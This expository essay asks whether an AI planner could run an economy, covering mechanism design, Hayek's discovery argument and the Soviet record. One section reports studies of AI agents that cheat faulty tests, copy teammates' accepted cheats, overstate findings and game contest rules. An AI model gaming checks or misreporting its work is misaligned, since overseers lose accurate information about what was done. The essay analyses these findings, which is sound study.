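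Suppose a manager can repair his old machines, for a certain gain of 10, or build a new production line that is equally likely to gain 40 or lose 60. The line loses 10 on average, so a firm that bears its own losses chooses the repairs. If the firm expects the state to cover a loss with probability q, its average result from the line is

½ × 40 − ½ × 60 × (1 − q) = 30q − 10

The manager's expected gain from the line is more than 10 when q, the probability of a rescue, is above two thirds. A manager who is 90 per cent sure of a rescue expects to gain 17 and builds the line, while the state can expect to pay 27.

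Kornai (2014), in a later study also called *The Soft Budget Constraint*, adds that the problem develops when firms come to expect rescues, not after a single rescue. He finds it in both capitalist and socialist economies. Guriev, in *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism*, explains that officials may keep a failing state firm alive because selling it would mean admitting a loss, and the state punishes them for failure. They prefer to gamble that the firm will recover.

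A computer has no career to protect, so it might avoid that temptation. But good intentions can also lead a planner to soften budget constraints. If the new line has lost 60 and closing the factory would cost the town 80, a benevolent planner pays the 60. Managers can predict this, so they build more lines. The ratchet effect has a similar cause. In both cases the planner does what is best once it knows the facts, and people anticipate this and act accordingly, so a planner that calculated perfectly and cared about everyone might be the easiest to predict.

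### Charging for a machine

Mechanism design is the study of rules that lead people with private information and their own interests to the result the designer wants. Hurwicz started the field in the 1960s by asking how a planner should reach a decision when many people each hold part of the information it depends on (VoxEU, 2007).

Suppose the planner has one machine, which is worth 10 to factory A, 7 to factory B and 4 to factory C. If the planner gives it free to whichever factory reports the highest value, all three managers have a reason to exaggerate. If they all report 100, the planner can only choose at random, and the machine produces an average value of 7 instead of the 10 it would produce at factory A.

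Now suppose the planner gives the machine to the factory that reports the highest value and charges it the second-highest. A gets the machine, pays 7 and gains 3. If A's manager said 12, nothing would change, and if he said 6, he would lose the machine. B or C could win only by claiming more than 10, and would then pay 10 for a machine worth 7 to B or 4 to C. The rule is incentive compatible, meaning that nobody can gain by lying, whatever the others say, because a manager's own report affects whether his factory gets the machine but not what it pays if it does.

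Designers can learn a lot from simple rules like this one, even if they may look too simple for a real economy. The revelation principle is that if a scheme can achieve a result when everybody acts in their own interest, then some scheme in which people just report their information truthfully can achieve it too. According to the Nobel Prize's account for general readers, economists use this principle by looking for the best scheme of truthful reports, which is often straightforward, and then translating it into a more realistic institution.

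The charge of 7 is the opportunity cost of giving the machine to A, because the machine would have been worth 7 to B. The planner has found this cost without private owners of machines, as Lange's board did with the price of steel. But the scheme works only if managers care about the payment. If the state covers C's losses (a soft budget constraint), C's manager can safely claim 100, and the scheme fails. The ratchet effect can ruin it too. If A's manager expects a report of 10 to bring a harder target next year, he may report 8 instead.

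Such schemes therefore bring payments back into the plan. The planner could charge factories in points instead of money, but this would work only if the points are scarce and managers can spend them on something else they want. The points then work much like money, and a manager who saves them makes something like a profit.

### What such rules cannot do

If the planner shares the 7 that A pays equally among the three factories, B receives 2.33. B's manager then has a reason to report 9.9, because that raises A's payment to 9.9 and his own share to 3.3. To prevent this, the planner must keep the money or spend it on something that doesn't depend on the factories' reports. In general, no rule can always pick the best allocation, always make payments among the participants sum to zero, and make truthful reporting everyone's best choice whatever the others report.

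Managers could also collude. A's manager could pay B's manager 1 to report a value of zero. A would then pay only C's 4 for the machine and be 2 better off after the bribe. The machine would still go to the right factory, but the planner would think that a second machine was worth only 4, when B would get 7 from it.

The best-known limit concerns trade between two parties. Suppose workshop D has a machine worth 4 to it, and workshop E would get 10 from it. A planner can get both to tell the truth by charging E the value D reports and paying D the value E reports. E then pays 4 and D receives 10, so the planner has to find the other 6. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if each side is unsure of the other's value and either might value the machine more, no rule can bring about every worthwhile trade unless somebody subsidises it or one side sometimes expects to lose by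 taking part.

The theorem applies to private bargaining as much as to planning, so it is not an argument for markets. The planner may even have an advantage, because if D has no right to keep the machine, the planner can auction it between D and E, and whoever values it more will get it. But a workshop that may lose its machines at any time has less reason to look after them.

### Parson's Max

In *Max*, Edward Parson (2020) asks what could still go wrong if an imaginary AI with unlimited computing power ran an economy for human welfare. The AI, Max, can solve any well-defined optimisation problem, but Parson does not assume that it has all the data it needs. He considers access to that data the weakest part of the idea.

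He also assumes that technology can't end scarcity, because materials are limited and people want many things for the status they confer. People still choose what to consume, so they have limited budgets and see prices in shops. Parson values this freedom for its own sake, and he points out that Max needs to see free choices to learn what people want. Some people still work, though perhaps far fewer than today, and nobody assigns them to jobs. Firms still exist, under human or AI managers, and Max deals only with what happens outside them.

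Quantity Max, the first of Parson's three versions, works like a traditional central planner. It tells every firm which materials and workers will arrive and how much to produce, and all the quantities match. Parson rejects it because managers still make decisions that Max can't see. They can cut quality, skim off materials, mistreat workers or pollute. Max could give more detailed orders, but then there would be little point in having managers. If Max abolished firms and directed workers itself, it would have the same problem with each worker.

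Price Max sets the price of everything and lets firms decide what to buy and make. This resembles Lange's price rule, except that Max also sets wages and shop prices. Managers can keep much of the profit, so they have a reason to save materials and improve their products. Parson thinks this removes many, but not all, of the problems with Quantity Max. But to set the right prices, Max has to collect the information that trade would have revealed, and it must suppress black markets. Even if it succeeds, it has mostly reproduced the prices of a competitive market.

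Parson therefore prefers a third version, Pigovian Max, named after the economist Arthur Pigou. Buyers and sellers agree on a price, and Max adds a tax or subsidy to correct for externalities, the harms and benefits that fall on other people. Suppose a litre of solvent costs 10 to make and does 4 worth of damage to a river. At a price of 10, a buyer who values it at 12 buys it, although its full cost is 14. With a tax of 4, that buyer stops, while one who values it at 20 still buys. Max doesn't need to know what the solvent is worth to either buyer, but it does need to know how much damage the solvent does to the river.

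Shoppers might see this as a sales tax that varies by purchase and is sometimes negative. Most goods might need little or no adjustment. The tax on fossil fuels could be very large, and Max might phase it in slowly to avoid ruining firms that had invested under the old prices.

Pigovian Max seems the most practical of the three, but it can still be misled. Parson accepts that traders who know an adjustment is coming might manipulate the initial price, and Max would then have to check it by calculating what it should be. He would let Max compel firms to hand over data, which he thinks would work well for sensors and internal accounts. For facts that people have to report themselves, he relies on incentive-compatible rules and penalties for lying, but admits that others may dispute whether these would be enough.

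His trust in accounts looks too optimistic, because he also wants Max to take away monopoly profits. Suppose a railway with no competitors earns 100 and spends 70, and Max lets it keep a normal profit of 10 and takes the other 20. If the managers spend 15 more on comfortable offices, Max takes only 5 and the railway still keeps 10. The accounts are truthful, but the managers have no reason to keep costs down. This is the ratchet effect again, except that Max takes the savings immediately rather than a year later.

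A similar objection applies to Parson's suggestion that Max could raise taxes without discouraging any trade. If Max knew the most a buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept, it could take part of the difference and the sale would still go ahead. But a buyer who is taxed more when she seems keener has a reason to understate what she would pay. By contrast, A's manager could safely tell the truth in the auction because his own report did not change what he paid.

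### Orders or prices

Parson's preference for prices is open to challenge, because *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) found no general reason to prefer prices to quantity orders. If the planner knows all costs and benefits, ordering the best quantity and posting the best price lead to the same output, and both require the same information. Producers have a reason to distort their reports under either method. They can also have a reason to cut costs under either method, though under a quantity order this requires that they bear some of the costs.

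The choice between ordering a quantity and posting a price matters when the planner is unsure of the costs and can't revise its decision at once. Suppose the best plan is to make 100 units, with the last one expected to cost 20. Each extra unit costs 2 more than the one before. The cost of every unit is equally likely to turn out 4 higher or 4 lower than expected, and only the producer will find out which. If the planner orders 100 units, it gets 100. If it posts a price of 20, the producer makes 98 units when costs are high and 102 when they are low.

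Whether that flexibility is useful depends on how quickly the benefit of an extra unit falls. Weitzman's formula for the average advantage of prices over quantities can be written as

Δ = σ² × (c − b) / (2c²)

Here σ² is the variance of the cost of an extra unit, which is 4² = 16 in the example. With each unit made, the cost of an extra unit rises by c and its benefit falls by b. If c is 2, posting a price is better than giving an order by 2 when b is 1, and worse by 8 when b is 6. Prices are therefore better than orders when the cost of an extra unit changes faster than its benefit, and worse when it changes more slowly.

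Weitzman's example of steep benefits is a special kind of ball bearing that a country can't quickly import. A shortage leaves machines idle all along the production chain, while extra bearings just go into storage, so a planner would do better to order the number it needs. Prices have an additional advantage when many independent firms make the same thing, because low-cost firms then produce more and high-cost firms produce less. Even so, Weitzman observed that large companies almost never run their divisions by internal prices. Ford and General Motors had tried it on a small scale and gone back to more traditional planning.

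His comparison would matter less to a planner like Max. He points out that if the planner could adjust its instructions continually and producers responded at once, the choice between orders and prices would depend on other things. An AI could revise its orders every minute, but a steelworks could not respond that fast.

Weitzman assumes that the planner can count what it gets, but Parson objects to Quantity Max because some things, such as quality, are hard to count. Prices alone don't solve that problem, because a factory that receives 20 for every pump can gain by making flimsier pumps, just as a factory with a quota can. Customers can stop this if they notice and buy elsewhere, and Pigovian Max, Parson's third version, has such customers because it leaves trade in place. The case for it therefore seems to depend more on the freedom to refuse a bad product than on prices.

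### When the producers are AI agents

A planner might avoid all this by putting AI agents in charge of the factories. If they shared its goals completely, they would have no reason to hide what they knew from it. But Parson doesn't think AI managers would necessarily share Max's goals. An AI might want to enrich its own firm or please its workers, or it might disagree with Max about what is good for society.

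Even an AI with no such loyalties may exploit flaws in how the planner grades its work, getting a passing score without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking, and instructions alone have not reliably prevented it. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces results that the evaluation group METR published in June 2025. Models cheated in 80 per cent of attempts with the original instructions, and the rate was the same when METR added "Please do not cheat." Those models are now old, but newer ones also cheat in some conditions.

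In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether AI agents learn to cheat from each other. He ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models, most of them on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution would fail. He told agents not to use tricks to pass the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could therefore submit correct code that failed, or report the fault. In many of the experiments, agents could also see a record of their teammates' code, with labels showing whether the system had accepted it.

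| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, before any work was on record | 33% |
| Only honest work on record | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat on record | 94% |
| A cheat on record after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

Vaid traced the 33 per cent to one sentence, in which teams read that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. The AI reviewer rejected 171 of the 172 cases of cheating it saw, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cases on record cheated. When agents read in the record that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance, cheating fell only from 96 to 68 per cent.

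He also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated on purpose, and nothing on record was marked as accepted. Cheating rose from 11 per cent in the first round afterwards to 30 per cent three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, however, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not.

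These agents behaved somewhat like a factory that meets a foolish target without telling the planner that the target is foolish. When an agent cheats, the planner sees a passed test and doesn't learn that the test is wrong. The agents were not lying about their costs, so the experiments don't reproduce the pump factory. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so it is uncertain how often this would happen in real production.

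The choice of model made a large difference. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. A planner could install the best-behaved model in every factory, but every factory would then share any weakness that model had. Testing one agent at a time may not reveal such a weakness. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that such tests can't show how a large group will develop.

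Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. In the networks, warnings held cheating to 12 per cent instead of 30. In small teams, 20 per cent of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent did so if the system had already accepted the cheat. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before then. For a planner, this would mean checking whether the pumps work before crediting the factory with them, and giving any agent that finds a fault in the target a way to report it first.

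## Discovering new products and methods

Even if every manager and AI agent answered the planner honestly, the planner would learn only what they already knew. In 1978, nobody could have said how many people would buy a portable cassette player that couldn't record, because the idea was unheard of. An economy can gain by using known facts better, as when a planner moves steel to the workshop that needs it most, or by discovering new facts. *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (Witt, 2013) notes that supporters of free markets credit competition with both. Sensors and better records, however, mainly help a planner use known facts.

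### Hayek on competition

Hayek argued in a 1968 lecture, translated as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002), that competition is a source of new facts. His argument has five steps.

1. People have a reason to hold a contest only if they don't know in advance who will win.
2. In an economy, nobody knows in advance which things are worth making, how scarce they are or who can make them most cheaply.
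3. People find this out by trying, and prices tell them where to look. Much of what they contribute is an ability to spot opportunities, which they couldn't write down for a government agency.
4. The results are unpredictable and disappoint many of the people who take part.
5. An organisation run from the centre can use only what its organisers know, so it misses what competition would have found.

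The fifth step is the weakest, because an organisation can also run trials and learn from them. Hayek also conceded that a computer holding all the knowledge anyone had or could acquire would produce more than a market does. He thought it unfair to hold markets to that standard, since nobody knows how to assemble that knowledge, and preferred to compare them with other methods people could use. By the same reasoning, his followers should compare markets with a planner who can experiment as well as calculate, not only with one who just calculates.

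Hayek accepted that his theory can't be tested in the cases that matter, because nobody can count the unknown facts that competition has missed. People can only check whether societies that rely on competition discover more than others, and he thought history showed that they do. He was mostly concerned with temporary circumstances, and he expressly set aside how competition affects technical progress. His lecture therefore says less about inventions than people who cite it against AI planners tend to assume.

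### Kirzner on alertness

The economist Israel Kirzner, who followed Mises and Hayek, tried to explain who makes the discoveries. Kirzner (1997) distinguishes discovery from deliberate search. Someone who has lost their keys knows what they are looking for and can decide how long to look, whereas an entrepreneur notices an opportunity she did not know she was missing.

Suppose a jam maker pays £3 a kilo for plums while farmers in the next valley, who would take £1, let theirs rot. Kirzner argues that people's past mistakes leave gaps like this one, and that nobody can plan a search for a gap they don't suspect. But in his account people tend to notice what they can profit from, so the prospect of earning up to £2 a kilo alerts somebody to the gap. When she starts trading, the two prices move closer together and the mistake disappears. A planner who abolished private profit would remove people's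 reason to look out for such gaps, and without market prices the gaps wouldn't be visible.

AI weakens the second premise. A computer can compare the value of plums in every valley without any prior hunch about them, so the difference between search and discovery matters less when searching takes little effort. The third premise also seems too strong, since scientists notice many things that bring them only recognition.

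A computer that matched every unsold plum to the existing demand for jam might still never invent a new product. Kirzner (1999), in *Creativity and/or Alertness*, contrasts his entrepreneur, who moves a market towards balance, with Joseph Schumpeter's, who upsets the balance by doing something new.

### The Walkman

Sony had most of what it needed for the Walkman before anybody proposed selling one. It already made the Pressman, a small tape recorder for reporters, which it turned into a player that couldn't record. Its research laboratory had separately developed headphones that weighed 50 grams, when most weighed 300 to 400. Sony's founders, Masaru Ibuka and Akio Morita, added the headphones to the project in March 1979, according to Sony Insider.

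Marketing experts questioned whether anybody needed a player as small as the Walkman, and Morita had to persuade Sony's board, according to EBSCO. The main objection inside the company was that people would not buy a cassette machine that couldn't record. Sony made 30,000, which at first looked like too many, according to *The First Sony Walkman Goes on Sale*. It had forecast sales of 5,000 a month but sold 50,000 in the first two months, five times the forecast (ProQuest, 2019).

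This fits Hayek's account well. A planner with a record of every tape recorder ever sold would probably have agreed with the experts. Sony learned that the experts were wrong only by putting the machine in shops.

The Walkman case is weaker evidence about private ownership. Ibuka and Morita ran a large organisation and could push a project through against expert advice, and the head of a planning agency could do the same. But if Sony's board had refused, another company could still have tried the idea, which would be impossible under a single planner. The Walkman is also famous because it succeeded. Other founders have overruled their experts and lost money, so the story doesn't show that founders have better judgement.

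### A planner that experiments

A planner can try many products without predicting which will succeed, as long as the successes cover the cost of the failures. If a trial costs 1, one trial in twenty succeeds, and a success is worth 40, then a hundred trials cost 100 and produce five successes worth 200 in total. The planner could pay rival teams to develop competing designs, sell small batches in real shops, and use AI models of consumers to weed out unpromising ideas beforehand. Sony's first batch was worth about $4.5 million at its shop price of roughly $150 each, an amount any national planner could afford.

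The simulated consumers are the weakest part of this. In a 2025 article on Human Progress, Marian Tupy and Peter Boettke object that AI processes data from the past and can't discover what nobody has imagined. They add that simulated markets don't reveal what people truly value, because nobody in them bears the consequences of a mistake. The sociologist Olessia Kirtchik similarly asks whether a model built on market data from before 2008 could have predicted that year's crisis, according to INDEP's *Article By Olessia Kirtchik On Algorithmic Prediction And Economic Planning* (2026). A simulation might do well with a new flavour of jam, which resembles things people have already bought, but it might have reproduced the experts' objection to the Walkman.

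Most of this criticism does not apply to real trials, because shoppers with limited budgets who choose between a new player and a new coat lose out if they choose badly. But the planner's staff, who decide what goes on sale, may not lose anything by their mistakes.

### Innovation councils

In 2020, the sociologist Maxi Nieto and his co-author Juan Pablo Mateo proposed institutions for developing new products and methods in a planned economy they call cyber-communism. Associations of entrepreneurs would propose projects, Investment Councils would decide which get resources, and Consumer Councils would advise on what people want. Nieto and Mateo expect more innovation than under capitalism, because society could spend on research what now goes to luxuries and to people who live off property. Projects would also not have to make money within a few months, and everybody could copy a new method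 at once.

Free copying would be an advantage. If a new method saves a workshop 10 hours of work a week and 1,000 workshops adopt it, it saves 10,000 hours a week, whereas a company with a patent may keep the method to itself. The planner would need another way to reward the inventor, such as a prize. Nieto and Mateo add that even if innovation were lower, they would not consider this a serious objection, because they also value democracy and equality.

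Their Austrian critics, economists in the tradition of Mises and Hayek, answer that the councils could employ inventors and managers but not entrepreneurs, since nobody would make a profit or a loss. Nieto Ferrández (2020) argues in *¿Es imposible el cálculo económico en el socialismo?* that this kind of argument is circular, since the Austrians assume that only markets can coordinate an economy and then conclude that planning can't. Victor Espinosa defends the Austrian position in *Cyber Planning, Private Property and Economic Calculation*, arguing that it starts from the choices of individuals and deduces the rest.

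Nieto is right that one version of the argument is circular. Defining an entrepreneur as somebody who risks private money means that the councils can't employ any, but it doesn't show that they can't find new products. The Austrians would do better to claim that people who risk their own money back unusual ideas more often and drop bad ones sooner, but they would need evidence for this.

In *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, Emanuele Martinelli argues on logical grounds that no AI could replace entrepreneurs. He distinguishes agents that only respond to a trigger, such as a speed camera, from those that find their own way to a fixed goal, such as a chess program. People can also set themselves new goals, and he argues that markets depend on entrepreneurs who do this. An AI system can't, in his view, because it gets its goals from its developers, its data or its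 users.

Martinelli's own examples weaken his argument. His entrepreneur has one general aim, profit, and sets smaller goals to serve it, such as buying a flat in London to rent out. An AI told to make people better off could set itself smaller goals in the same way. Martinelli also leaves decentralised forms of planning for another paper, so his argument doesn't apply to councils in which people propose the projects.

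### Twenty funders

Hayek warned that discovery stalls when a majority can stop a few people from experimenting. A simple calculation shows why this matters for the councils. Suppose an idea is good but odd, so that any one funder has only a 5 per cent chance of backing it. If twenty funders judge independently, the chance that at least one backs it is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If all twenty are copies of one AI model with the same judgement, they either all back it or all refuse, so the chance is 5 per cent again.

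| Who decides | Chance that a good but odd idea gets money | Average number of backers |
|---|---|---|
| One funder | 5% | 0.05 |
| Twenty independent funders | 64% | 1 |
| Four groups of five copies | 19% | 1 |
| Twenty copies of one model | 5% | 1 |
| A council of twenty, by majority vote | less than one in a billion | almost none |

Twenty copies spend as much on average as twenty independent funders, but they back the same idea twenty times. The council does worst, even though its members may be the same twenty funders. Real councils discuss proposals first, and one enthusiast may win the others over, as Morita did, so the last figure is far too low. Still, an inventor can persuade one funder much more easily than eleven council members.

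The arithmetic doesn't favour markets as such. Twenty independent funders pay for one project per idea on average, yet 36 per cent of the ideas get nothing because some get several backers. A planner with the same money could fund every idea once, but only by paying for many that it thought were bad. In practice there are also far more possible ideas than there is money to fund, so somebody has to choose among them.

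A planner could try to create independent judgement by giving separate budgets to different people, or to AI models from different developers. It could then check whether this worked by counting how many ideas they both fund. Two independent funders who each back 5 per cent of 10,000 odd ideas should have about 25 choices in common, while two copies of the same model would have all 500 in common. Independent funders might agree more often than chance because some ideas are visibly better, but an overlap near 500 would mean the second funder adds almost nothing.

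Keeping the funders independent is harder. If the planner sets their budgets for the next year, they have a reason to back projects the planner favors, much as factory managers hide good results to avoid a higher target. The planner would have to promise to keep paying for decisions it disagreed with, and each promise would make the planning less centralized.

### Who stops a failed project

APG's reply to Sandbu accepts that AI can experiment, but raises the question of who would decide which failed experiments to abandon and which to give a second chance. In a market, a project ends when nobody will put more money into it, but a planner can always find more, so firms come to expect rescues.

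An AI planner might be good at stopping projects that aren't worth finishing, because it has no career to protect. If finishing a project costs another 8 and there is a 10 per cent chance of a success worth 50, the expected return is only 5, so the project should stop, however much the planner has already spent. But the 10 per cent is a guess, and a planner that judged the Walkman by its slow first weeks might have stopped it just before sales took off.

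Decisions to continue a project need to be spread across many funders as much as decisions to start one. The planner could give each team a fixed sum, refuse to top it up, and let the team ask other funders for more. If twenty independent funders all refused, the team would have to stop. This would work only if the planner could resist rescuing teams when their closure put people out of work.

### What AI has discovered so far

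Tupy and Boettke's claim that AI can't discover what nobody has imagined is already false in mathematics. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the new algorithm for linear programming, both from late 2026, were not already in any database. AI also does a growing share of the work of improving AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that one model carried out a late stage of another's training from a fairly vague instruction, and that Anthropic says its Claude model can handle the incremental work between major changes of approach.

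Other results from 2026 are much weaker. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The AI agents ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their findings in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but still did not fully match it.

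That was a single technique, but other tests had similar results. In November, five models fell below the target on 25 research challenges in machine learning, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026). MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a Princeton project in which researchers rejected the papers that AI agents had written. It also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a separate test rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent when the testers let it keep its earlier reasoning, so a poor result may partly reflect how the test was set up.

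Mathematics suits AI because answers are cheap to check. Suppose a model finds a correct proof once in a thousand attempts, and a program can check each attempt for a penny. Checking 5,000 attempts then costs £50, and the chance that at least one is correct is more than 99 per cent. If each check required a £1 million product launch, the same search would cost £5 billion. Epoch AI's test lies between the two, because the models could measure whether a training technique worked, but each measurement took an expensive experiment.

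A clear score helps AI find better methods, but AI may game it. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* tested three models on a contest to train an image-recognition program to 94 per cent accuracy as quickly as possible. Claude Fable 5 beat the existing record but also exploited flaws in the rules. AI finds work without a simple score harder, but can still do much of it. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged models on their organisation's everyday work, including graphic design and planning research, and the best ones scored 65 per cent.

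A planner's AI may be better at finding new methods than new products. Engineers can test a stronger alloy or a cheaper battery in a laboratory, and the alloy will be just as strong next year. It is harder to check whether people will want a new product, because they may want it only after seeing their friends use it, and may have lost interest a year later.

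## The record of state planning

No country has yet let a computer plan its whole economy, so the best evidence about central planning comes from states where officials planned mostly by hand. The longest-running case is the Soviet Union, where Gosplan, the state planning committee, planned most of the economy from 1928 until the late 1980s.

### One year at Gosplan

By the 1960s, a year's plan came together roughly as follows.

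1. In spring, Gosplan turned the party leadership's priorities into provisional targets for each ministry, usually last year's output plus a few per cent.
2. The ministries divided the targets among their factories.
3. In summer, the factories sent back requests for the steel, fuel and parts they would need.
4. In autumn, Gosplan drew up a material balance for each important product, which compared the amount available with the amount requested.
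5. Around the end of the year, the government approved the plan, and a supply agency assigned each factory its suppliers. Many factories got their final targets after the year had begun, and ministries kept changing them.

A first draft of the balance for steel might look like this.

| Steel available | Million tonnes | Steel requested | Million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 100 | Machine building | 50 |
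| Imports | 3 | Construction | 35 |
| Stocks | 2 | Weapons | 15 |
| | | Consumer goods | 15 |
| Total | 105 | Total | 115 |

Gosplan could order another 10 million tonnes from the steelworks, but this would set off the rounds of extra inputs that Leontief's method adds up. A computer can finish those rounds in seconds, but Gosplan's staff worked by hand until the late 1960s and had time for only one or two. They usually closed the gap by cutting requests instead, perhaps by 6 million tonnes for consumer goods, 3 million for construction and 1 million for machine building. The balance would then be correct on paper, but if the builders needed all 35 million tonnes they had requested, they would run out of steel before the end of the year.

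By the early 1980s, Gosplan itself balanced about 2,000 products. Nove estimated that all the plans, including those of other agencies and ministries, covered about 48,000 items, so each item represented an average of 250 of the country's 12 million products. A balance for steel pipes could therefore be correct in tonnes even if half the pipes were the wrong width.

Modern computers would remove most of these arithmetic difficulties. They would help much less with the summer requests, in which managers asked for more than they needed because they expected Gosplan to cut the amounts.

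### Growth and slowdown

Western economists estimate that Soviet output grew by 5 to 6 per cent a year between 1928 and 1940, by about 2 per cent in the 1940s, which included the war, and by 5 to 6 per cent again in the 1950s. Growth then slowed. The exact figures are uncertain because the state judged managers by the output they reported, which gave them a reason to exaggerate it. *Economic Growth and Slowdown* (Harrison, 2002) compares three sets of estimates.

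| Source | Growth a year, 1960s | Growth a year, early 1980s |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet government | 6 to 8% | 3.5% |
| CIA | nearly 5% | less than 2% |
| Grigorii Khanin, a Soviet critic of the official statistics | about 4% | less than 1% |

The Soviet government reported that the economy was 10.8 times as large in 1987 as in 1950, but the CIA estimated that it was 5.8 times as large. Harrison prefers the CIA's figures, though he thinks economists should keep improving them.

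The Soviet Union was catching up with richer countries until 1973. In the late 1920s its output per head was about a third of western Europe's and a fifth of America's. By 1973 it was half of western Europe's and slightly more than a third of America's. After that it fell sharply relative to western Europe's. Income per head rose by about half under Leonid Brezhnev, who led the country from 1964 to 1982, but three quarters of that gain came in the first half of his rule.

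Easterly and Fischer (1994) found in *The Soviet economic decline* that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world, once they accounted for investment and education. They blamed falling returns to investment. Japan and South Korea also grew by investing heavily, but Soviet industry seemed less able to replace workers with machines. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is low when extra machines are of little use without extra workers.

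Two formulas show why the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers matters. If K is the number of machines and L the number of workers, output of √(KL) has an elasticity of 1, and output of 2KL/(K + L) has an elasticity of 0.5. The table keeps the workforce fixed.

| Machines per worker | Output, elasticity 1 | Output, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 141 | 133 |
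| 4 | 200 | 160 |
| 8 | 283 | 178 |

With the lower elasticity, output can never reach 200, however many machines the planner builds. Easterly and Fischer left open whether planning made it difficult to substitute machines for workers. If it did, one possible reason is that Soviet ministries preferred building new factories, which needed new workers, to re-equipping old ones.

This explanation is less certain than the slowdown itself. Beare, in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, found a simple error in the statistical work and reported that correcting it substantially changed the results, to which Easterly and Fischer published a reply. Other economists put more weight on slower technical progress, the cost of moving oil production to Siberia, and the shrinking number of farm workers who could move to factories. Military spending probably mattered less than many people assume, since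 Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, found some evidence that it contributed but called the effect modest.

Some socialists also fault the planning system. In *The Plans That Failed*, Sunkara, Beggs and Burgis (2025) credit it with rapid industrial growth but say that chronic shortages, bad incentives and political rigidity caused its collapse. They argue that even Hungary's partial market reforms could not overcome the system's structural flaws, and they want socialists to combine social ownership with markets.

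### What people could buy

Soviet consumption per head rose by about 70 per cent under Brezhnev, according to Harrison. The encyclopedia entry *Economic Growth, Soviet* adds that the state spent relatively heavily on education and health for most of the period. Yet men's life expectancy fell from about 64 years in the mid-1960s to about 62 around 1980.

Estimates of Soviet income per head in the late 1980s range from 12 to 57 per cent of the American level. Economists disagreed mainly about how far to mark down the value of goods that were badly made or hard to find. A family that has the money for a refrigerator but waits three years for one is worse off than a family with the same income that can buy one immediately.

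Shortages existed alongside waste. According to *ИИ-коммунизм*, an August 2026 article from the Russian news site Vesti.ru, pyramids of tinned seaweed became a symbol of the planned economy because planners had scheduled mass production of it for 1981 to 1985 and hardly anybody wanted it. A computer with daily sales figures would have detected the unsold tins within weeks. Soviet shop staff knew about them too, but the canneries had to meet their targets whether or not the tins sold.

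The civilian economy also produced few new products. Kornai, the economist who described soft budget constraints, listed about a hundred major civilian innovations since 1917 and traced only one, synthetic rubber, to a socialist country. The Soviet Union did much better in weapons and space flight, where the leadership knew what it wanted and could test whether it worked. Several aircraft design bureaus also competed for the same orders. This suggests that a planned economy can innovate where it keeps rival teams, though the state also gave those teams the best engineers and materials.

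Harrison concludes that the Soviet economy was not a success in productivity or welfare, and that it began and ended at about the world average.

### Famine and repression

Between 5.5 and 8.5 million Soviet people died in the famine of 1931 to 1933. The government had forced farmers into collectives and taken their grain to feed the cities and pay for imported machinery. In early 1933 it barred starving peasants from leaving Ukraine and other regions to look for food. During the terror of 1937 and 1938, the police shot about 680,000 people.

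In China, Mao's campaigns killed tens of millions of people and put ideology above science, as The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* recounts. Most of the victims died in the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, the rush to industrialise that began in 1958. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) found that during the famine, more people died in places that grew more food per head. It traced this to procurement quotas that the state based on expected harvests and could not adjust in time.

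Suppose each person needs 200 kilos of grain a year. The planner expects a harvest of 300 kilos per person in district A and 220 in district B, so it sets quotas of 100 and 20 kilos per person. Bad weather then cuts both harvests by a fifth, to 240 and 176. If officials still collect the full quotas, people in A keep 140 kilos and people in B keep 156. The more fertile district goes hungrier, although the two districts together grew enough to feed themselves.

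Better data would not have been enough to prevent the Soviet famine, although satellites and grain sensors could have shown a planner the poor harvest in time to lower the quotas. Soviet leaders received reports of starvation in 1932 and 1933 but still exported more than a million tonnes of grain in each of those years. When the 1937 census counted fewer people than Stalin had announced, he suppressed it and had its organisers arrested. Officials who learn that they can be shot for reporting accurate figures will also give false ones to a computer.

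Whether central planning makes such governments more likely is a separate question, but in these two famines planners could take food from the people who grew it, which made their mistakes and indifference much deadlier.

### Was early industrialisation a success?

Soviet steel output rose from about 4 million tonnes in 1928 to 18 million in 1940, and a largely peasant country became an industrial power that could build more tanks than Germany. This is the best peacetime evidence for central planning.

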